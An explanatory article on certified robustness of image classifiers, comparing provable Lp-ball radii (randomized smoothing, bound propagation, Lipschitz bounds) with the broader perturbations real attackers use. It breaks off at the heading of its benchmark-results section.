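# Certified robustness radii compared with the perturbations real attackers use

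## What a robustness certificate is and what attackers are free to change

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a machine-learning model gives the same output for every input within a stated distance of a given input. Researchers developed such proofs, mostly for image classifiers, after two groups independently showed around 2013 that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. Many defences followed, but stronger attacks broke most of them. With a certificate, no attack, known or future, can succeed within the stated distance, but people who attack deployed systems have no particular reason to stay within it.

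A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Suppose one reads road signs for a car, and three attackers want it to mislabel a stop sign. The first alters the digital photograph of the sign, shifting its colour values by amounts too small to see but calculated to change the label to "speed limit". The second puts a few black and white stickers on the sign, an attack that researchers have carried out on a real sign classifier, according to the US standards agency NIST (2025). The third twists the sign on its post. People can see the stickers or the tilt, but they can still read the word "stop". Each of these changes is a perturbation, which is any change to an input that an attacker hopes will change the output. The usual kind of certificate can prove that the invisible change won't alter the label, but it normally doesn't cover the stickers or the tilt.

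### Threat models and certificates

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because without one nobody could design an experiment capable of proving the defence wrong. The road-sign attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. The attacker's knowledge can range from every parameter of the model ("white-box" access) to only the answers it returns to submitted pictures ("black-box" access). A certificate holds even against someone who has the whole model, so it restricts only what the attacker can change. The paper also holds that an attack outside the stated threat model does not break a defence, so the certificate remains true even if the sticker makes the car behave badly.

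In symbols, let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the starting input and $r$ a distance. A certificate at radius $r$ is a proof that

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le r,$$

where the double bars stand for some way of measuring the size of a change. The certified radius is the largest $r$ for which somebody has obtained such a proof. It may fall well short of the true distance to the nearest input with a different label, so a missing certificate does not mean that an attack exists. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on one family of certified networks, stress that being robust and being certifiable are independent properties. A network may resist every change within some distance while nobody can prove it. A simple linear classifier, by contrast, allows an exact calculation of the distance to its decision boundary,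 and that distance may turn out to be tiny.

The proof shows that the label is stable, but doesn't show that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if the model is confidently wrong about $x$, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that this is a problem for security, because an input that an attacker has already altered can also receive a valid certificate. For example, a stop sign with stickers on it could be certified as a "speed limit" sign.

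Researchers therefore score models by certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and has a certificate for at a stated radius. Some papers call this verified robust accuracy. If a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly and 70 of those 90 have a certificate at radius 1, its certified accuracy at radius 1 is 70%. Wrongly labelled images don't count, even if they have a certificate.

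### Measuring the size of a change

Nearly all certificates measure distance with an Lp norm. Four of these norms matter here, and a picture of three grey pixels can show how they differ. Suppose the pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an attacker sets all three to 0.5. The changes are +0.3, −0.4 and 0.

- L0 counts the changed values: 2.
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
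- L2 is straight-line distance, by Pythagoras: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- L-infinity is the largest single change: 0.4.

A real photograph has many more values. A common size for classifiers is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. Computers usually store each value as a whole-number brightness level from 0 to 255, so one level is 1/255 on the scale from 0 to 1. An L2 change of 1, spread evenly over the whole image, moves each value by 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026, which is 0.66 of a brightness level. A change of 8/255 in every value, which many experiments allow the attacker, has an L2 size of about 12.2.

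An attacker can also concentrate the same L2 budget on fewer pixels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, say that a perturbation with an L2 size of 1 could change one pixel by 255 levels, ten by 80, a hundred by 25 or a thousand by 8. "Pixel" has to mean a single colour value here, since turning one full-colour pixel from black to white has an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73. The table shows the arithmetic for some changes to a 224 by 224 colour image.

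| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 0.66 of a level | 150,528 | 388 | 1.0 | 0.0026 |
| Every value moves by 8 levels | 150,528 | 4,722 | 12.2 | 0.031 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 1 |
| A picture with a black left half and a white right half moves one pixel to the right | 672 | 672 | 25.9 | 1 |
| A black sticker, 50 by 50 pixels, covers a mid-grey area | 7,500 | 3,750 | 43.3 | 0.5 |

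Few people would notice the one-pixel shift, but it is more than twice as large in L2 as changing every pixel value by 8 levels. The sticker covers about 5% of the image.

A small-ball certificate is one whose set is all inputs within a small Lp distance of the starting input. A "ball" in mathematics is everything within a given distance of a centre. Cohen and colleagues built a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, that was right on 67% of unaltered images and had a certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5. At radius 3, their best certified accuracy was 12%. These numbers show what "small" means in this field, though later methods have done better.

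A certificate's guarantee depends on its norm as well as its radius. An L2 ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions contains all L-infinity changes of size up to $r/\sqrt{d}$, but not all larger ones. For the photograph above, a certificate at L2 radius 1 therefore gives no guarantee against an attacker who can change every value by one full level. Covering changes of 8 levels everywhere would take a radius of 12.2. Cullen and colleagues warn that an attacker who works in a different norm from the certificate can evade it. Papers nonetheless tend to use only one norm. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats only L-infinity, which it describes as standard for work that trains models to be certifiable. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) proves an L2 result and lists other norms, along with attacks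 such as rotation that keep an image's meaning, as an open problem.

### What attackers are free to change

Small Lp balls became the usual threat model because they are easy to define. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined whether real attackers face such limits. They found well over fifty defence papers in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it by at most some small Lp distance. They then sorted plausible attackers into five classes by the constraints those attackers would face in practice.

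Under the tightest constraint, *indistinguishable perturbation*, the attacker is given an input and must alter it so that no human could detect the change. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a real product or service whose attackers would be bound in this way and found no compelling case. The invisible attack on the stop-sign photograph is an example of this class, but it comes from the laboratory. Many attackers would prefer a subtle change, for deniability or to delay discovery, but would use a visible one if the subtle one failed.

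In a *content-preserving perturbation*, the attacker still starts from a given input but can change it in any way that preserves the content. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that compares the stream with the original. The viewers want to see the fight, so they will accept cropping, a thick border, or video filmed from a television screen. A person who uploads intimate pictures of somebody else to humiliate them works under the same constraint, since the victim must remain recognisable.

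With *non-suspicious input*, the attacker may present anything that looks genuine to an onlooker, and doesn't have to start from a given input. For example, a group of people banned from a building might try to get past cameras that check faces at the door and guards who watch for odd behaviour. Any one of the group may try, in any disguise that passes for an ordinary uncovered face.

With *content-constrained input*, the attacker needs to fool only the machine, but the input has to carry a payload. A spammer's message must still advertise something, and a malware author's program must still run and do its damage. Spammers often make image spam from scratch, so there is no original picture from which to measure a distance. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, also belong in this category, because the attacker can use any wording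 that gets the forbidden answer.

The last case is *unconstrained input*. A thief trying to open a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can hold anything in front of it.

A small-ball certificate covers only indistinguishable changes, and not all of those, because some, such as shifting an image by one pixel, are large in every Lp norm. Content-preserving changes such as crops, borders and stickers lie far outside any small ball. Enlarging the ball helps only up to a point, because a large enough ball includes pictures of other things. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on handwritten digits by altering only the background around each digit. The best defence of the time, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, failed on every image. The digits stayed legible, but the changes were so large that a ball big enough to include them would also have contained images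 of other digits, and no classifier could correctly give all of those images the same label.

A certificate covers only the inputs near a particular $x$. In the remaining classes, the attacker chooses $x$, so there is no fixed input on which to centre the ball. The attacker may not need to perturb $x$ either. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. The 2019 ImageNet classifier described above has 67% accuracy on unaltered photographs, so it would misclassify about one random picture in three.

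In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023), Mangal, Leino and colleagues accept that an image's rotations do not form an Lp ball, but defend small-ball certificates as a minimum requirement. An attacker with more freedom can usually make the small changes too, so a model that fails on those is also unsafe under looser rules. They add that nobody can write a formula for whether two images mean the same thing to a person. If a second neural network judged similarity instead, an attacker could fool both networks at once. Proofs of robustness to particular transformations, such as rotation through a limited angle, avoid part of this difficulty.

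The minimum-requirement argument is sound for an attacker who controls the digital file. It is weaker for the attacker with the stickers, who controls the sign but cannot adjust individual pixels in the car's camera image. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users, with full access to them, and concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make small changes to a model's input and are not limited to small changes either. By that account, the ball contains some changes that the attacker cannot make and omits others that the attacker would make. Gilmer and colleagues note that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down.

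### Two meanings of "coverage"

Papers on certificates often discuss coverage, which can mean either the share of *inputs* that get a certificate or the share of *attacks* that fall inside the certified set. NIST is referring to the first when it notes that randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an input, typically certifies only a subset of test samples. Certified accuracy measures something close to the first share but gives no information about the second, which depends on what attackers do.

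*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) distinguishes between what its certificate covers and what attackers can change. It studies language models that flag malicious network traffic. The attackers have an L-infinity budget, while the certificate is in L2. At an L2 radius chosen to contain that budget, one model was both correct and certified on 69.4% of samples from one traffic dataset, and another on 55.0%. The paper warns against describing such figures as full coverage or extending its results to attacks outside the L2 ball.

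*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) defends its focus on L2 by saying that the norm "already covers many security-relevant adversarial threats", including stickers on traffic signs and low-energy patches. This is true in the sense that every change to an image has some L2 size, but a certificate covers a sticker only if its radius is at least that large. A radius of 1 covers a patch of 10 by 10 pixels only if the patch's values differ from those it hides by no more than about 15 brightness levels on average (root mean square), so the sticker would have to be very faint. The black sticker in the table would need a radius of 43.

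A certificate rules out an attack only when the input has one and the attack stays within the certified radius. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter faces 1,000 attempts, of which 20 are pixel changes with an L2 size below 0.5 and the rest are crops, blurs and stickers. If 49% of images have certificates at that radius, the certificates would rule out about 10 of the 1,000 attempts. This assumes that the attackers' images resemble the test set, but an attacker who can choose the starting image will prefer one without a certificate.

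## Proofs for small changes: how certified radii are calculated and what limits them

Nobody can test every picture in a small ball around a photograph. Even if each of the photograph's 150,528 colour values could only stay the same or move one level up or down, there would be 3 to the power of 150,528 pictures to test. Running attacks takes less computation, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the network classifies every picture in the ball correctly. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a network that reads handwritten digits. A standard attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts could not make the network misread an "eight", but an exhaustive search within the same limit of 0.1 per pixel found a version that the network read as a "two".

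A proof has to cover every input within the certified radius. Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies of the input. Bound propagation calculates limits on the output layer by layer, and a Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change as the input changes.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing takes an ordinary classifier $f$, the base classifier, and builds a new classifier $g$ from it. To classify a picture, $g$ makes many copies, adds fresh random noise to each, runs them all through $f$ and returns the most common label. The noise is usually Gaussian: every colour value moves by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The standard deviation of that curve, $\sigma$, sets the strength of the noise. In symbols,

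$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f$ gives label A to a noisy copy with probability at least $p_A$, and gives each other label with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ then returns A for every input closer to $x$, in L2 distance, than

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

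Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies to the left of $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share back to a position. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$. $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A$ at least 0.99 and $p_B$ at most 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

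Noise of this strength typically moves each colour value by about half the range from black to white. Its L2 size on a 224 by 224 photograph is about 194, more than 160 times the certified radius. The method works roughly because the attacker's change is so small compared with the noise.

The proof is easiest to follow with only two labels, A and B, so that $p_B = 1 - p_A$.

1. The noisy copies form a cloud around $x$. If an attacker moves the picture by $\delta$, the whole cloud moves by $\delta$ and keeps its shape. When $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds largely overlap.
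2. The only known fact about $f$ is that A wins at least 99% of the old cloud. So imagine an opponent who may redraw the regions where $f$ answers A or B however they like, provided A keeps 99% of the old cloud. The opponent wants A to have as little as possible of the new one.
3. The opponent can give B only 1% of the old cloud, and will spend it on points that are common in the new cloud but rare in the old. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, the ratio between new and old rises steadily in the direction of $\delta$. The opponent's best choice is therefore a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with everything beyond it going to B. Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma.
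4. That leaves a calculation in one dimension. The boundary lies $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away from $x$, which is 1.16 in the example. After a move of length $\lVert\delta\rVert$, A's share of the cloud is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma)$. It falls from 99% to 91% at a distance of 0.5, to 63% at 1 and to 50% at 1.16. Until then A still wins the vote.

With more than two labels, the same reasoning also limits how much the runner-up can gain. A's smallest possible share equals the runner-up's largest possible share at the $r$ in the formula.

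The worst-case classifier, which has a flat boundary, could exist, so nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. The proof doesn't depend on how the base classifier $f$ works inside, so smoothing applies to networks of any size or design. But $f$ has to recognise very noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on pictures with the same noise added.

A larger $\sigma$, meaning stronger noise, gives a larger radius for the same vote but wipes out detail. Cohen and colleagues got their 67% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures with $\sigma = 0.25$, and it fell to 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, point out that no single noise level does well at both small and large radii. They use an additional smoothed classifier to choose $\sigma$ for each picture. Their certificate holds only where both the label and the choice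 of $\sigma$ provably stay the same, so the final radius is the smaller of the two radii. Choosing $\sigma$ this way adds about 60% to the computation.

### The sampling ceiling

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure runs $f$ on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label, then on 100,000 fresh copies to count how often $f$ returns that label. From the count, it calculates a lower limit that has at most a 0.1% chance of being above the true $p_A$. It sets $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$, which simplifies the radius to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, and abstains if the lower limit is not above one half. A lower limit of 0.99, the value in the worked example, requires $f$ to return the winning label for about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies.

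Even a unanimous vote doesn't show that $p_A$ is 1. If all $n$ copies agree, the lower limit is $0.001^{1/n}$, because a unanimous vote would have less than a 0.1% chance if $p_A$ were any smaller. For 100,000 copies, the limit is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.81σ. So at $\sigma = 0.5$ the procedure can't certify a radius above about 1.9, even if $f$ returns A for every possible picture and the true radius is infinite.

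| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower limit on $p_A$ at 99.9% confidence | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 4.35σ |

Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies and 5σ about 24 million, and the network must run in full on each copy. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies, so at that speed 5σ would take more than seven hours. More computing power therefore increases the radius very little, and a much larger radius requires raising $\sigma$ and accepting the loss of accuracy.

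### Smoothing in high dimensions

The formula for the L2 radius does not include $d$, the number of values in a picture. Cohen and colleagues argue that high-resolution pictures may even allow larger radii, since a large version of a photograph stays recognisable under noise that would obscure a small one.

The usual way to get an Lp certificate for $p$ above 2 is to divide the L2 radius by $d^{1/2-1/p}$, so the certified radius shrinks as $d$ grows. For L-infinity, the divisor is the $\sqrt{d}$ given earlier. In the example, the L2 radius of 1.16 becomes an L-infinity radius of 0.003 on a 224 by 224 photograph, about three quarters of one brightness level. Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other norms better, but three papers in 2020 showed that they offer little improvement for norms above L2.

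Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied noise that is independent and symmetric and has the same distribution for every colour value. Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of all $d$ values. An attacker who adds a small amount $\epsilon$ to every value raises the sum by $d\epsilon$. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, because independent errors partly cancel. A few multiples of $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ per value are therefore enough to flip the vote. For L-infinity, the largest radius that anyone can certify from the vote shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the top two labels satisfies

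$$r_\infty \le \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right).$$

In the worked example, the right-hand side is 0.0091, or 2.3 brightness levels. Gaussian noise already certifies 0.76 of a level, so another noise distribution could improve on it by a factor of about three at most. Noise drawn uniformly from a fixed range, with the same standard deviation, does far worse and cannot certify more than about 0.003 of a level.

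Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, dropped the assumption that the noise is independent. They asked how strong noise must be if it is to guarantee an Lp radius $\epsilon$ for every possible base classifier, whenever the gap between the top two vote shares exceeds $\delta$. For $p$ above 2, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) must be at least of the order

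$$d^{\,1-2/p}\,\epsilon^2\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta^2}$$

in 99% of the colour values. The reason is that the noise has to hide the attack. If any statistical test could reliably tell the original cloud from the shifted one, somebody could use that test as the base classifier and the vote would flip. An L-infinity attacker can change all $d$ values at once, which adds up to an L2 shift of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, so the variance needed to hide it grows in proportion to $d$.

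Certifying changes of 8 levels everywhere in the image, with Gaussian noise and $p_A = 0.99$, would require a $\sigma$ of about 5.2, more than five times the whole range from black to white. That much noise would leave hardly any of the picture. Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying in L2 and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ is almost the best that smoothing can do for L-infinity.

The most general of these results, from *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020), allows the noise to vary in any way from one input to the next. Its only accuracy requirement is the weak one that, after smoothing, some base classifier can still distinguish any two inputs at least one unit apart. Even so, the certified radius cannot exceed the order of $\min(1, d^{1/p-1/2})$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ for L-infinity and does not grow with $d$ for L1 and L2. The theorem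 does not specify the constants, so it shows how the limit scales with $d$ but not its value for a particular image.

Yang and colleagues also point out that their theorem covers only methods that use nothing but the label probabilities, so a method that collects more information about the base classifier could do better. One existing method already did, but it was 100 times slower. Later work reduces the dimension. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds the noise in a smaller space that leaves out statistically insignificant features of the data, and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) also smooths in lower-dimensional spaces, for L2 certificates. None of the three impossibility results applies to methods that calculate an L-infinity certificate from the network's weights without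 adding noise.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts with a range for every input value and calculates a range for every value in the next layer, and so on to the output. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, describes each range by its centre and its half-width. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights $W$ and adds constants $b$. If the inputs have centres $\mu$ and half-widths $\rho$, then, as Gowal and colleagues set out, the outputs have

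$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad \rho' = |W|\rho,$$

where $|W|$ is the same table without its minus signs.

Suppose two pixels have brightness 0.5 and 0.2, and an attacker may change each by up to 0.1. A neuron that computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.5$ has centre 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.9 and half-width 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so its value lies between 0.4 and 1.4. A second neuron, which computes $x_1 - 2x_2$, has centre 0.1 and half-width 0.3, so its value lies between −0.2 and 0.4. Most networks then apply a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The first range stays the same, and the second becomes 0 to 0.4.

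The last layer gives one score per label, and the network predicts the label with the highest score. If the lowest possible score for the predicted label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the calculation is a certificate. It takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

These ranges always contain the true values, but they can be far too wide. Suppose $a$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The difference $a - a$ is always zero, but interval arithmetic subtracts the largest $a$ from the smallest and the smallest from the largest, and gets −0.2 to 0.2. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that intervals bound each quantity separately and cannot express a relation such as $x = y$. In a network, every pixel feeds many neurons whose values are later combined, so this widening happens repeatedly.

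Boxes also fit badly around tilted shapes, a problem that *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) calls the wrapping effect. For example, eight layers that each rotate a pair of values by 45 degrees make a full turn, so the output equals the input. But at each layer the method draws a new upright box around the tilted old one. Each new box is 1.41 times as wide as the last, so after eight layers the box is 16 times too wide. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) shows that the bounds can grow exponentially even in linear models.

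Linear relaxation avoids much of this by tracking formulas instead of numbers. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) gives the example of a network that steers a drone. The distance $x$ to an intruder lies between 4 and 6, the angle of approach $y$ lies between 1 and 5, and the steering angle must not exceed 20. One neuron computes $2x + 3y$, which lies between 11 and 27, and another computes $x + y$, which lies between 5 and 11. The steering angle is the first minus the second. Plain intervals put it between 0 and 22, so the proof fails. But it could reach 22 only if $x$ and $y$ were at their largest in one neuron and at their smallest in the other, which is impossible. Subtracting the formulas gives $x + 2y$, which lies between 6 and 16, so the steering angle provably stays within the limit.

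In this example both neurons are always positive, so ReLU leaves their values unchanged. When a neuron can be positive or negative, ReLU is not linear over its range, so the method bounds it between two straight lines. For the neuron above with values $z$ from −0.2 to 0.4, the upper line can be $\frac{2}{3}(z + 0.2)$. At $z = 0$, the true output is 0, but the line allows values up to about 0.13. *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) identifies this gap and the loss of relations between quantities as the two main causes of loose bounds.

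Tighter descriptions take more computation, according to *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026), which lists options ranging from intervals, through linear functions and many-sided shapes, to polynomials. One of the methods in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* gives nearly optimal bounds, but its running time grows with the cube of the width of the widest layer, and it was already too slow for a small network on 32 by 32 pixel photographs.

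Gowal and colleagues instead kept the loose intervals and trained the network to suit them, by penalising it for the worst scores that the intervals allowed. They started with a radius of zero and raised it slowly. Surprisingly, training with loose intervals works better than training with tighter linear relaxations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* cites the explanation that tighter relaxations make the training objective discontinuous and harder to optimise. But networks trained for certification are generally far less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary ones, as Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*.

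### Exact verification

If a relaxation is too loose to settle a question, a verifier can split the question into cases. In the drone example, plain intervals give an output range of 2 to 16 when $y$ is between 1 and 3, and 6 to 20 when $y$ is between 3 and 5. The output is therefore between 2 and 20, which is enough for the proof even without formulas. Cutting each input range into $N$ pieces shrinks the error at least as fast as $1/N$. This is practical for two inputs, but halving the range of every colour value in a photograph would produce $2^{150{,}528}$ boxes.

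For image networks, it is usually better to split on neurons. A ReLU neuron either passes on a positive value or outputs zero, and its formula is exact within each case. Branch and bound calculates a relaxed lower bound on the gap between the predicted label and its rivals in each case, discards the cases where the bound is above zero, and splits the rest again. It stops with a proof when no cases remain, or with a counterexample when it finds an input that gets another label. The process must end because a network with every neuron fixed to one case is linear, but $m$ undecided neurons can produce up to $2^m$ cases.

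Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which Kaulen and colleagues cite as the reason it takes so much computation. Strictly, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether some input in the region breaks the property. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one can be as hard as solving for true/false values that satisfy a set of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", which is itself an NP-complete problem.

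A short construction shows why. Each variable of the puzzle becomes a network input between 0 and 1. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the expression $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b - (1-c))$ equals 1 if the clause "a or b or not c" is true and 0 if it is false. The expression $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ is zero when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The network adds up the first kind of expression over all clauses and subtracts the second for every variable. With $k$ clauses, its output equals $k$ at a solution of the puzzle and is lower everywhere else. The allowed inputs form an L-infinity ball of radius 0.5, so proving that the output stays below $k$ throughout the ball means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

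A fast exact verifier would provide a fast algorithm for all NP-complete problems, and nobody knows of one. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* says that complete verifiers take exponential time in the worst case, which is true of existing algorithms, but the link to NP-complete problems doesn't prove it for every possible algorithm. Kaulen and colleagues report that, in practice, difficult cases often can't be solved within a reasonable computing budget. Gowal and colleagues gave their exact solver ten minutes per picture, tried a relaxation if it ran out of time, and counted the picture as attackable if that failed too. This method can underestimate certified accuracy but can't overestimate it.

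### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast a network's output can change. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define a function as $K$-Lipschitz in L2 if

$$\lVert f(u) - f(v) \rVert_2 \le K \lVert u - v \rVert_2 \quad \text{for all } u \text{ and } v.$$

Some networks choose between two labels by the sign of a single score, $f(x)$. For such a network, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) gives the certified radius as $|f(x)|/K$, where $K$ limits how much the score can change per unit of change in the input. If the score is 0.6 and $K$ is 2, a change to the input smaller than 0.3 cannot bring the score to zero.

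With more than two labels, the radius depends on the margin, which is the gap between the top score and a rival score, and on how fast that gap can change. If $K$ bounds how fast the whole list of scores changes in L2, the gap can change up to $\sqrt{2}K$ times as fast as the input, because one score can fall while the other rises. If $K$ only bounds each score separately, the factor is $2K$. Suppose the top two scores are 2.0 and 0.8, and $K$ is 1. The margin is 1.2, so the radius is 1.2/1.41, or 0.85, under the first assumption and 0.6 under the second. Dividing by $K$ alone is an easy mistake and would give 1.2, which neither assumption justifies. The certificate uses the smallest radius over all rivals, which may not be the runner-up's if the gaps have different constants.

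Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid but often very loose bound on $K$ for the whole network. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, although the two layers together leave the input unchanged and have a true constant of 1. Ten layers with a constant of 2 would shrink the radius by a factor of 1,024. The constants used for individual functions can also be too large. Luo and colleagues show that the correct constants for sigmoid and softmax are 1/4 and 1/2. Earlier papers had used 1, which is safe but gives smaller radii than necessary.

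Designers avoid most of this looseness by building networks from layers that preserve distances. These layers use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so each layer's Lipschitz constant is exactly 1 and so is the product. This severely restricts which layers they can use. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution that processes each channel of a picture separately, and treats opposite edges as joined, preserves distances only if it just shifts the channel and perhaps flips its sign. Their network therefore mixes information between neighbouring positions by shifting parts of the data. Its largest versions have between one and two billion parameters. They left out attention, which language models rely on, because there is no straightforward way to control its Lipschitz constant.

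Once $K$ is known, computing a certificate takes one run of the network and one division. Cullen and colleagues say that Lipschitz methods can be ten or more times faster than smoothing, but that they suit fewer network designs and often give smaller radii.

Smoothing also has a Lipschitz proof. If $p(x)$ is the probability that $f$ gives label A to a noisy copy of $x$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ is a $1/\sigma$-Lipschitz function of $x$ for any $f$. The constant comes from the noise, whereas other Lipschitz methods have to build it into the network. Dividing the function's value by this constant gives the same radius as before, $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

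### Certain and probabilistic guarantees

Bound propagation, exact verification and Lipschitz bounds give deterministic guarantees, which hold with certainty if the mathematics and the program are correct. Rounding is a small exception, because computers store numbers with limited precision. *InTAct* (2025) notes that interval arithmetic is strictly valid only if the program rounds every range slightly outwards, but it treats the errors as negligible for its own purpose, helping networks learn new tasks without losing old ones. Rounding errors could more easily invalidate a certificate whose margin is close to zero.

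A sampled smoothing certificate holds with a stated probability, usually 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that an unlucky noise sample produces a false certificate, and it doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. It applies to each certificate separately, so a system that certifies a million inputs could expect up to 1,000 false certificates. When a method combines several sampled steps, their error probabilities add up. Sun and colleagues, who certify both the noise level and the label, allow each step half of the total error probability.

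The certificate also applies to an ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies, while a deployed system can use only a limited number. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure abstains when the vote is too close, and has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a different label from the ideal vote. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

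An attacker can exploit this without leaving the certified ball. Near the ball's edge, label A may have barely more than half of the vote, and the system will then abstain most of the time. A car that gets no answer about a stop sign may be no safer than one that gets a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear lead. In the worked example, requiring A's share to stay at 60% or more reduces the radius from 1.16 to 1.04, and 1,000 copies would then almost always be enough for the system to decide.

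## Benchmark results: how large certified radii are and what they say about inputs in use

Researchers compare certification methods on a few public collections of labelled pictures. CIFAR-10 has colour pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as frogs and aeroplanes. ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 of those classes at 64 by 64 pixels. The same L2 radius allows a larger evenly spread change in smaller pictures. An L2 change of 1, spread evenly, moves each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 4.6 brightness levels, compared with 0.66 in a 224 by 224 photograph.

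### Scores from 2025 and 2026

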